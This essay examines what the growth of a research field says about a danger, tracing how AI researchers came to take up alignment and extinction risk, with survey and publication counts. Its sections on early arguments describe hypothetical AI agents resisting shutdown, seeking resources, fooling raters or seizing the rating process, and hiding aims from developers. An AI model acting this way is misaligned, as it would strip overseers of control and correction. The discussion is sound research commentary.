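In the interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Frickel said it is largely a mistake to think the best new ideas drive science. He argued that a good idea is necessary but not sufficient, and that ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances. His main example shows that organising can also help a bad idea. Opponents of climate science organised before climate scientists did, and built a movement that blocked meaningful American policy on greenhouse gases. An outsider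 who judged by organisation and influence alone would have had some reason to believe the opponents.

Muehlhauser's cases show that a movement's growth can depend heavily on who benefits from it. He thinks the largest single reason for the success of neoliberalism, the movement for freer markets and smaller government, may be that its policies favoured big business and the rich, who could pay to spread it. Environmentalism grew even though it tended to obstruct their projects, so its growth is harder to explain by its backers' interests. This counts in environmentalism's favour, but a popular movement can still be wrong about a particular hazard.

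A field can grow because of an error. Snodin and Kinniment's *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining* recounts how a false report of controlled fusion in 1951 convinced several governments that a race had begun, and they rapidly expanded their own research. By about 1955 fusion research could sustain itself. By contrast, funders came to see RNA vaccines as a dead end in the mid-1990s because injected RNA had deadly side effects in animals. Two scientists worked on the problem for about a decade and solved it in 2005. Until then, the field's small size was weak evidence about whether the idea was sound.

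Agreement within a new field is weak evidence too, because people choose whether to join. Suppose 1,000 biologists hear an argument that some technology is dangerous, and the 50 who find it convincing go to work on it. A survey of the new field would find almost everyone worried, although 95 per cent of those who heard the argument were not persuaded. Something like this may happen in AI safety research, where many prominent researchers say one author's writings led them to join, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. The 50 biologists may still be right, since they may be the only ones who thought about the argument at any length.

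The next generation of researchers may join for the jobs. By then the field has salaries, students and a reputation to protect, and a finding that the danger is negligible would threaten all three. These incentives can shape the field's views even if everyone is honest. A researcher who comes to doubt the danger can move to another subject, which leaves the field more unanimous.

A field's existence is stronger evidence of a real danger when a field would have been unlikely to form around an unreal one. Suppose an outsider gives a danger a 10 per cent chance of being real, and thinks a real danger would have a 50 per cent chance of acquiring a field within 20 years. If committed believers and a rich funder would give an unreal danger a 30 per cent chance of acquiring one, the field's existence raises the outsider's estimate only to 16 per cent. If an unreal danger would have just a 5 per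 cent chance, because money is scarce and reviewers are hostile, the estimate rises to 53 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that an outsider should find out who paid for the field, and what they believed beforehand, before treating its size as evidence.

### Converts, predictions and unwelcome results

People who join from a neighbouring field are better evidence that a danger is real than people who arrive already convinced, especially if a result changed their minds. Quantum computing was a small subject until 1994, when Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to break widely used codes. Mathematicians and computer scientists who had ignored the subject could check his reasoning, and quantum computing was an established field within two years.

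Researchers may also join a field because it has funding. The chemist Ned Seeman spent about 20 years working largely alone on building structures from DNA before other groups joined him in the early 2000s. His results and better tools attracted them, but the American government had also just begun a large nanotechnology programme. It therefore helps to ask whether converts came before the grants and what they gave up. Some of the biologists who warned about mirror bacteria, for example, had turned against their own projects. An outsider should also ask about people who examined the danger and did not join, since a list of converts leaves them out.

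Enthusiasm or funding can explain a field's growth more easily than a successful prediction, provided that sceptics expected a different result. Most warnings involve steps that researchers can test before any catastrophe. Balloon measurements of CFCs, for example, confirmed one step of Molina and Rowland's argument ten years before anyone reported the ozone loss over Antarctica. If a field's warnings imply nothing observable before the disaster, its growth cannot make up for the missing test.

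Researchers also earn trust by publishing results that make their own subject look less urgent, as Drexler did with his 2004 paper on grey goo. Such results show how the field treats things that turn out to be harmless, which affects how much weight its warnings deserve. Suppose its researchers warn about 95 per cent of the real dangers they study, and a reader thinks a possible danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real. If the researchers also warn about 90 per cent of the harmless things they study, a warning raises the reader's estimate only to 10.5 per cent. If they warn about 20 per cent of the harmless things, it raises the estimate to 35 per cent.

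An outsider can get a rough idea of how readily a field clears suspected dangers by looking for ones it has investigated and found harmless. If it has examined fifty and cleared none, either it picked only real dangers to study or it has trouble concluding that anything is harmless.

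## How AI researchers came to engage with alignment

For about sixty years most AI researchers paid no attention to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is now an ordinary research topic, and companies that sell AI depend on it. Some people first came to the subject because they thought AI systems much smarter than people might escape human control and kill everyone. Many who work on alignment still reject that idea. Outsiders should treat alignment and extinction as separate subjects, because a researcher can spend a career on alignment without forming a view on extinction.

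### Warnings with nothing to test

Some of the earliest warnings came from eminent people. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, thought we should expect "machines to take control", a remark that the machine learning researcher David Krueger (2023) quotes in *Facing AI extinction*. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Science* that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

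The statistician I. J. Good gave a fuller argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

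Understandably, few AI researchers followed this up. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) describes most such thinking before 2000 as extremely speculative. When the writer Vernor Vinge warned in 1993 of the "physical extinction of the human race", he could not point to any system that behaved as he feared. The astronomer Martin Rees later placed him at or beyond "the visionary fringe", but went on to co-found a Cambridge centre that studies such risks.

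In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, which set out to build safe advanced AI and later turned to studying its dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, with money from the technology millionaire James Martin. Some of the work was now done at a university, but computer science departments had little part in it.

These writers pictured an AI as an agent that chooses whatever action best serves its goal. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal would give such an agent reasons to gather resources and to protect itself, since it can't achieve anything once someone has switched it off. Nate Soares and colleagues later showed that it is hard to design an off switch that the agent has no reason to interfere with, because the designers must decide how much the agent values being switched off.

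1. If it values shutdown less than carrying on, it resists anyone who tries to press the switch.
2. If it values shutdown more, it behaves in ways that force people to press the switch.
3. If it values the two equally, it takes large risks, because it can force a shutdown whenever they turn out badly.

AI researchers discussed the long-term dangers at least once in this period, at a 2009 meeting at Asilomar. According to *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), it ended in scepticism about the whole endeavour. An outsider who heard of the meeting would have learned that some specialists had considered the worry and were unimpressed.

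### A student looks for the experts' reasons

Krueger was an outsider who knew the arguments that AI systems might seek power and resist shutdown, but he made the usual inference that "researchers must have good reasons not to be worried". In 2013 he went to the University of Montreal to study deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. He expected to find that the experts had those reasons, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't thought about the risk. In *Diary of a Doomer* (2026) he reports that mostly they hadn't thought about it.

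Over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen once AI was superhuman. Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth". The others looked at him as if he were crazy, and seemed surprised that he had a view at all.

Krueger is not a neutral witness. He now runs Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Krueger's memories are more than ten years old, come largely from one laboratory, and make him look far-sighted.

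His supervisor, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, however, confirms the main point even though it reflects poorly on him. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that for most of a career that began in 1986 he did not think about harmful uses of his work, because his results seemed so far from human abilities. He also thinks he was "not paying enough attention" to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI.

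Krueger met a few researchers who welcomed the idea of AI replacing humanity. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), has argued publicly that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Someone with this view might be certain that humanity was about to disappear and still see nothing to warn about. The outsider's argument assumes that specialists agree with the outsider about what counts as a danger, and some AI researchers don't.

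### Open dismissal

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it, newspapers simplified it, and AI researchers began answering questions about the end of the world. Krueger thinks they engaged with the topic only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. From then on, outsiders were dealing with rejection rather than silence, and rejection usually comes with reasons they can judge.

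Researchers most often said the danger was too far off. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early" because AI was "eons away". Andrew Ng, a leading deep learning researcher, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. This was a sensible position in 2012. The field had been through several waves of excitement and disappointment, and Krueger himself had thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

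By 2015 the argument that human-level AI was too distant to worry about had weakened, and outsiders could find the evidence against it. In Bostrom's unscientific poll of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050. Researchers had also just made a conspicuous mistake about timing. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that building a machine that could describe the content of an image would take another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years, but Google announced one a month later.

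Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, liked to tell colleagues about the physicist Ernest Rutherford. In 1933 Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that distinguished scientists can be badly wrong about how near a breakthrough is, but it doesn't show how often, because people rarely retell the dismissals that proved correct. A better objection to the argument from distance is that it only concerns when the danger might arrive. Feigenbaum could have been right about the date and still had no reason to think people could control the machines.

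Other researchers found the subject too vague to be science. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had explored the questions decades earlier in a brief paper and decided they were too remote to think about productively. His position in 2015 was "I am a scientist. Show me the evidence." This was a fair complaint about Bostrom's example of a superintelligent machine that turns the planet into paperclips, since nobody knew how to build such a machine and test it. It was less fair to the work on off switches, because anyone who knew some decision theory could check the mathematics. A sceptic could still doubt that real AI systems would resemble the agents in that mathematics.

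Some of the dismissals were about the people who were worried. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Khatchadourian that the dispute was "really about religion". Krueger remembers Bengio attributing the concern to people reading too much science fiction. Bostrom was an easy target because he was a transhumanist who hoped to live forever and had signed up for cryonics. Early supporters of nanotechnology had lost the goodwill of scientists in much the same way. An outsider could reasonably have concluded from Bostrom's beliefs that his circle was unusually receptive to dramatic ideas about the future, but those beliefs didn't help settle whether the off-switch problem had a solution.

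Researchers also called the subject a distraction from privacy, unemployment and other problems that AI was already causing or soon would. Like the same complaint about mirror bacteria, this is about priorities, not the size of the danger. Bostrom feared the opposite, that interest in the immediate problems would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term".

Some of the people who did nothing about the risk were worried about it. At a Royal Society meeting in 2015, an attendee told Bostrom that nobody would be able to contain advanced AI. Bostrom replied that people tended to think the problem was either hopeless or so easy that it would solve itself, and that either view gave them a reason to make no effort. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, put himself in the hopeless camp. In an exchange quoted on the blog New Savanna (2015), he told Bostrom that AI would arrive "no sooner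 than 2070" and that political systems would use it "to terrorize people". When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

Outsiders often assume that scientists who carry on with their work think it is safe. This was true of the scientists behind the first atomic bomb test, but Hinton carried on with AI research while expecting bad results, which he thought were at least half a century away.

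### Politeness

Russell had started speaking publicly about the danger in 2013, before Bostrom's book appeared. Krueger recalls that deep learning researchers discounted him, despite his expertise, because they associated him with an older style of AI. Bengio's laboratory did debate the danger by email in early 2015, in a thread with 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. In person, Bengio pointed out that whales have bigger brains than people and aren't superintelligent. This shows that size alone does not produce intelligence, but few people worried about AI had said that it did.

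At a meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015, the physicist Max Tegmark brought together AI researchers and people worried about AI. The meeting led to an open letter, signed by many prominent researchers, calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". Musk then offered ten million dollars in grants, and researchers applied. Academics in other fields had begun to respond too. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book in the journal *Futures*, came from a university centre for science policy.

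The following year, Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It mostly set aside superintelligence and described accidents that an ordinary machine learning researcher could study, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its reward ignores vases. Leading machine learning conferences began holding safety workshops, and researchers soon built small simulated worlds to measure these problems. Burden and colleagues describe one set, AI Safety Gridworlds, in which standard algorithms of the time performed very badly.

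Colleagues at conferences stopped mocking Krueger. When he told them he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they said it sounded interesting and then described their own work. They had accepted AI safety as one more specialism without asking whether the worry behind it was correct. The field had become respectable partly because it had narrowed, so its growth in these years is weak evidence for or against the risk of extinction.

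### Alignment becomes useful

From about 2020 alignment had a commercial use. A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. This training teaches it a great deal but doesn't specifically teach it to answer questions helpfully, and early users needed skill to get good work out of it. Companies wanted a model that would simply do what people asked.

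One widely used remedy came from alignment research. People compare or rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training adjusts the language model to earn high predicted ratings. This makes the language model much more useful, but it rewards answers that people approve of, which are not always the answers they would want if they knew more. Burden and colleagues explain that this might become dangerous because a sufficiently advanced system could win more approval by fooling its raters or taking control of the rating process than by being helpful.

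Researchers who had told their students that alignment was a waste of time came to accept it as a central technical problem. According to Krueger, they usually held that the alignment problem was obviously real but didn't threaten human survival. They had taken up the subject because it made products work. A chemist might similarly study how a compound breaks down because customers want a longer shelf life, and publish extensively on it without considering whether the fragments are poisonous.

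### The 2023 statement

Krueger says that by 2022, professors who had been in the field as long as he had were coming to him with serious worries about extinction, often hinting at the subject first to see how he would react. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in AI the risk had been "a taboo topic", and that "researchers feared for their careers" if they raised it. People who wrote about how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI lend this some support. They say that senior researchers contacted them, worried about how such work would affect funding for AI research.

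On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger says he initiated the statement, which Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other AI researchers signed. After that, a young researcher who raised the subject could point out that some of the most respected people in the field shared the concern.

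The sentence was short enough for people with different worries to sign. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, and two days later he explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2023) that he was concerned about AI and robots acting directly on the physical world while vulnerable to hacking. He added that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements". The number of signatures shows that many researchers were willing to put their names to a statement that mentioned extinction, but not that they agreed on how it might happen or how likely it was. Reasons came later, in longer documents such as *Managing AI Risks* (2023), which AI researchers from Berkeley, Toronto, Freiburg and Tsinghua helped write.

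Stigma explains only part of the earlier quiet. Hinton and Bengio were secure enough to raise the alarm years earlier without risking their careers. By their own accounts, they weren't hiding a fear of losing control to AI. Bengio suspects that people want to feel their work does good, so they turn away from thoughts that suggest otherwise. He writes that he was "looking the other way". If he is right, researchers more often failed to consider the risk than kept quiet about concerns they already had, and a promise of anonymity would not have drawn a warning from him in 2015.

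### What changed their minds

Bengio has described his change of mind in enough detail to separate the possible causes. He read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible* in 2019. He understood its argument about misaligned goals but carried on as before, because he still thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected to be. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in the kind of deliberate reasoning he had thought was missing. He revised his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. Then he read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

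Hinton changed his mind at about the same time. He had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. In May 2023, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he said that digital systems had an advantage he had underrated: "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." People have to teach one another slowly. Engineers had been able to copy a neural network from one computer to another for decades, but language models gave him a reason to think about what that implied. Analytics India Magazine reports that he cut his forecast for superintelligence from 30–50 years to 5–20.

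Krueger fits the pattern even though he had met the arguments about AI takeover before 2012. He entered the field because of an online course in which Hinton demonstrated that deep learning worked. In a single afternoon, his estimate of the time until advanced AI fell from a century or more to a couple of decades.

In all three cases, argument alone had not persuaded the researchers to worry about powerful AI. New capabilities convinced them that it might come soon, and the older arguments then gave them reasons to fear it. Without those arguments, ChatGPT would have looked like nothing but good news. Commercial usefulness brought far more people into alignment research, but none of the three gives it as a reason for worrying about extinction.

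The sequence also helps to interpret the field's earlier calm, which rested mainly on a forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. To use invented figures, suppose an outsider in 2012 saw a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within fifty years and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if it came, for an overall risk of 10 per cent. If researchers' lack of concern persuaded the outsider to cut the first figure to 20 per cent, the overall risk would fall to 4 per cent. When leading researchers shortened their forecasts in 2023, the outsider might have raised the first figure to 80 per cent, and the overall risk to 16 per cent. The chance of catastrophe if human-level AI came stays at 20 per cent throughout, because researchers who had not studied whether people could control such a system gave the outsider no reason to change it.

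Both men had something to lose by changing their minds. According to Fortune (2026), Hinton said on leaving Google that he regretted his life's work. The BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never said that. He has nevertheless moved his research, and *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, in The Next Web, reports that in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million to build AI systems that are safe by default. He now has an institution that depends on the danger being real, but he changed his mind two years before founding it.

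The two men's opinions count for less than two independent ones, because they have known each other's work for decades and reacted to the same products. Their forecasts also changed so much within a few months that neither the old dates nor the new ones deserve much confidence.

### Researchers who are not persuaded

Many AI researchers have seen the same systems and still reject the extinction argument. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema and co-written by Dhanya Sridhar of Mila, the Montreal institute where Bengio works, argues that focusing on a rogue superintelligence "may itself be harmful" because it could distract people from mass surveillance and disinformation. *Existential Risk?*, a letter from DeepLearning.AI, the education company Ng founded, argues that time regulators spend on AI launching nuclear weapons is "time that they're not spending" on data privacy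 or competition law. In a keynote that Futurism describes, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked, "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?"

Another complaint is that talk of extinction benefits AI companies. Nature's 2023 editorial, excerpted in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argues that such talk attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Amba Kak, the institute's director, thinks that letters from industry leaders are "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". She may well be right about the letters, but the companies did not invent the worry. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* is by someone who was already involved with the issue in 2009, before any of today's prominent AI companies existed. Companies can also profit from the worry without it being mistaken.

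Other critics dispute the argument itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to fill in a survey because it told respondents to assume that researchers would eventually build a machine better than people at every task. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes his objection that the focus was on "How much should we worry?" Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say they want to engage with their critics but find "no standard argument to respond to". They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the answer. Their complaint is still serious, because people can defend a claim indefinitely by changing the argument whenever somebody answers it.

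Some of the most specific criticism of the original argument has come from people who study the danger. That argument assumed that a single AI would improve very suddenly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that a new technology usually follows a slightly worse version of itself. Eric Drexler, who had earlier proposed molecular assemblers, suggested that advanced AI might consist of many separate services, each with a limited task.

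Ben Garfinkel questioned the inference that because most possible goals would lead an AI to seek power, the AI that people build will seek power. Most combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane include at least one open window, but engineers do not choose combinations at random. They would notice an open window on a test flight and fix the design. AI developers might likewise notice a system of modest ability grabbing resources, and correct it. Others reply that a capable system might hide its aims from developers until they could no longer correct it. The analogy cannot settle this disagreement, but researchers can at least test whether existing systems deceive their developers.

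Burden and colleagues reviewed these objections and concluded that the case remained plausible. The most rigorous estimate they knew of was a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070, far below Krueger's "more likely than not". Researchers who published reasons for doubting their own founding argument have passed one of the better tests of a new field, although they have not agreed on the probability of catastrophe.

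### The outsider in 2010, 2016 and 2023

The four links from danger to outsider changed a good deal over these years.

| Year | Attention | Detection | Speech | Transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Almost none among AI researchers | Weak: no relevant systems to examine | Hardly tested, since few had a view | Weak: small institutes and online forums |
| 2016 | Some: grants, workshops and a research agenda | Fair for small accidents, poor for extinction | Easier to dismiss the danger than to voice fear | Strong, though often in caricature |
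| 2023 | Strong | Disputed, with no decisive experiment | Much freer | Very strong |

In 2010 an outsider could take AI researchers' lack of concern as decent evidence that human-level AI was not about to arrive, because they worked with the technology every day and would have noticed if it were close. But their lack of concern was almost no evidence about whether people could control such a system, because most of them had never considered the question.

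An outsider in 2016 heard from several famous researchers that the danger was remote or silly, and from a few others that it was real. Counting the opinions on each side would have been misleading, because worrying about the danger carried a stigma. It would have been better to ask each critic whether they thought advanced AI could be controlled or only that it was far off. Critics who relied on timing might also have said what kind of machine would change their minds. Several things that researchers thought distant in 2015 had arrived by 2023.

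By 2023 many experts had spoken up about the dangers of AI, so nobody could sensibly cite their silence as evidence that it would be safe. But they did not all use the same vocabulary. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) points out that one faction describes the dangers in terms of safety, while others talk about ethics, security or economics. Someone who searched the literature for only one of these terms could easily mistake disagreement for silence.

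The silence about a solution did become informative. In late 2023 Hinton told Rothman, in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, that the research question was how to prevent AI systems from ever wanting to take control, and that "nobody knows the answer". Many capable people are now looking for one, and anyone who could demonstrate a reliable method would have strong reasons to announce it and a worldwide audience. All four links are strong for such an announcement, so if an outsider hasn't heard of a reliable method, there probably isn't one yet.

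## How much of academia has taken up alignment

By 2023 some of the best-known people in AI had warned that it could cause human extinction, but they were a tiny part of their field. Several groups have counted papers or surveyed researchers to find out what the rest do and think, and their results seem to conflict. Papers on keeping advanced AI under control are still a small fraction of what AI researchers publish, yet the typical survey respondent puts the chance of extinction, or something comparably bad, at about one in twenty.

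### Counting papers

AI researchers publish mostly at peer-reviewed conferences. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 to compare safety researchers with ethics researchers. In their terms, safety researchers try to keep very capable systems under human control, while ethics researchers study present harms such as discrimination.

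They drew up lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms from surveys of each subject and kept every paper that matched at least one term. They then used a language model to judge whether each of those papers was relevant. This left 6,442 papers, about 6 per cent of the collection. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both. The yearly total rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. The 2025 figure is lower because it leaves out two of the largest conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, whose proceedings were not yet in the databases.

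The safety-only papers made up 2.8 per cent of the collection. This is only a rough measure of alignment research, since "safety" here also includes neighbouring work such as protecting models from attack. The keywords also caused errors, because an alignment paper that used none of the listed terms never reached the language model, and a single ethics term was enough to put a paper in the mixed group.

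Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a different method and got a similar total. Silva had a language model assign one main subject to each of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classed 2,182 of them, or 3.1 per cent, as safety research. Nine of the ten conferences are also in Roytburg and Miller's collection, so the agreement mostly shows that the two ways of sorting are consistent. In Silva's data, safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, or from about 35 papers to about 1,300. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the safety literature, dates the start of the growth to 2016 and attributes it partly to the spread of deep learning.

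Both counts leave out preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review or without it. Roytburg and Miller give sensible reasons for this. Preprints are unreviewed, many reappear later as conference papers, and there was no practical way to search them all without distorting the results. But the omission matters when judging whether a field is silent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which did much to open the subject to ordinary machine learning researchers, was a preprint. Companies also post a great deal of work this way. According to *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), AI preprints written entirely by industry researchers roughly doubled between 2023 and 2024. A count of conference papers therefore probably understates recent work, especially by companies.

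### Safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller also found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations on papers stayed within one camp, either safety or ethics. If the same people had chosen their co-authors at random, about half would have.

The 83.1 per cent figure probably overstates how cleanly the field divides. Roytburg and Miller also report 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers, and the three figures are exactly consistent with a calculation that uses only two groups. But 51 per cent of the authors in the network had published work with terms from both lists, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left these people out or assigned each to one group.

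Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest routes between the safety and ethics camps. This makes contact between the camps look very fragile, but the figure was still 86.4 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, and has little to do with safety and ethics. In their summary, Roytburg and Miller give the figure for papers instead of authors, writing that 5 per cent of papers carry more than 85 per cent of the links between the camps.

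The two camps have reasons to keep apart. Many ethics researchers complain that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing, and some engineers complain that calls for justice are too general to guide the design of a model. Silva, who argues that AI safety neglects harm to Black people, found that 78 per cent of ethics papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 11 per cent of safety papers. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. This result is partly due to the definitions, because the language model had to choose one subject for each paper and its instructions listed discrimination under ethics.

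Ethics researchers know a lot about how AI systems go wrong once people use them, so they could be useful critics of arguments about catastrophe. But they seldom write with safety researchers, so safety papers probably get less of this criticism before publication than they otherwise would.

### Asking the researchers

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which was sent in 2016 to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The researchers asked them to suppose that machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and to divide 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. Of those contacted, 352 replied to the survey, and the median probability given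 to the worst effect, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5 per cent.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the question in 2022 and 2023. They also report a median of 2 per cent from a separate 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The table compares these results with two newer surveys with different questions.

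| Year of survey | Replies | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if machines outdo people at every task | Median 5% |
| 2019 | 524 | 20% | Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, as in 2016 | Median 2% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | The same | Median 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | The same | Median 5% |
| 2024 | 4,260 | 4–8% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
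| 2026 | A panel of AI experts | Not a mass mailing | Chance by 2100 of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The median stayed at 5 per cent from 2022 to 2023 and the average fell from 14 to 9 per cent, even though researchers brought forward their forecast for machines that outperform people at everything by 13 years, to 2047, over the same period.

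The 2023 survey also put one of three more direct questions to each participant, chosen at random. These asked for the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with different conditions:

- from future AI advances, with no time limit: median 5 per cent;
- from people's inability to control advanced AI: median 10 per cent;
- from future AI advances within 100 years: median 5 per cent.

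Extinction through loss of control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, so the wording evidently affected the answers. AI Impacts acknowledges in its methods *FAQ* that some participants had outcomes other than literal extinction in mind. The effect was even larger in an experiment with members of the public, whose estimates of the risk fell by a factor of nearly a million when the researchers first gave them examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but their 5 per cent is still not a precise measurement.

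Critics suspect that worried people are more likely to reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying participants and sending an invitation that did not mention risk. It also found that the median was 5 per cent among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman AI, the same as the overall median. This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the result, although 85 per cent of those invited in 2023 did not take part and might have answered differently.

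The 2024 survey in the table has a lower response rate. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, invited 99,516 authors and reported a response rate of 7.6 per cent, counting everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4 per cent, about the share whose answers were analysed. AI Impacts also ran its own 2024 survey. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view of the technology in its title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

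The panel figures for 2026 come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed experts in May and June. The median expert also gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35 per cent of respondents to AI Impacts' survey said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. Opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys asked different questions and are only loosely comparable.

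### Granting a risk without studying it

Researchers give extinction a 5 per cent chance when asked but otherwise publish very little about it, partly because the survey raises the subject for them. Writing down a number takes a minute, whereas a paper takes months and needs a method that reviewers will accept. In 2023 only about 10 per cent of participants said they were particularly interested in the social effects of superhuman AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many AI experts highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety.

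The agreement between people who had thought about the subject and people who hadn't makes the surveys more trustworthy as a record of opinion, but it also suggests that the typical answer of 5 per cent does not come from research. In terms of the four links, a survey can make up for a failure of speech by asking people for views they would not have volunteered, but not for a failure of attention, because someone who has never examined a danger can report only a first impression.

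People can also take a risk seriously and still worry more about something else. The 2024 survey let each person name one thing, and the most common answers were malicious use, misuse and misinformation. Someone who thinks misinformation is certain and the chance of extinction is 5 per cent might name misinformation. The 3 per cent figure for people who named existential risk is compatible with the median estimate of 5 per cent, because the two figures come from different questions.

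AI Impacts' surveys offer a more direct explanation. They summarised Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. In 2023, 54 per cent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. A researcher who holds all three views has a reason to leave the subject to others or work on it later.

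In 2023, 55 per cent of researchers surveyed said that people's concerns about future AI risks came almost entirely or to a large extent from misunderstanding AI research. Researchers can believe this and still give a median estimate of a 5 per cent chance of disaster, if they think the danger is real but that most people worry about the wrong version of it.

### Using the methods without testing the claim

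Researchers can work on alignment without forming a view on extinction, so the rise in safety papers does not show that more researchers are examining that danger. Silva found that 94 per cent of safety papers rely on automated measurements, such as a model's score on a standard test. Such measurements suit work on making today's models behave better.

Researchers assess the claim of catastrophe when they look for a flaw in the argument, estimate how likely its steps are, or test an assumption behind it, for example by checking whether models resist being switched off or hide their aims from developers. Automated measurements can help with some of these tests too, so Silva's figure does not show how many papers bear on the claim. The total number of safety papers does not show this either.

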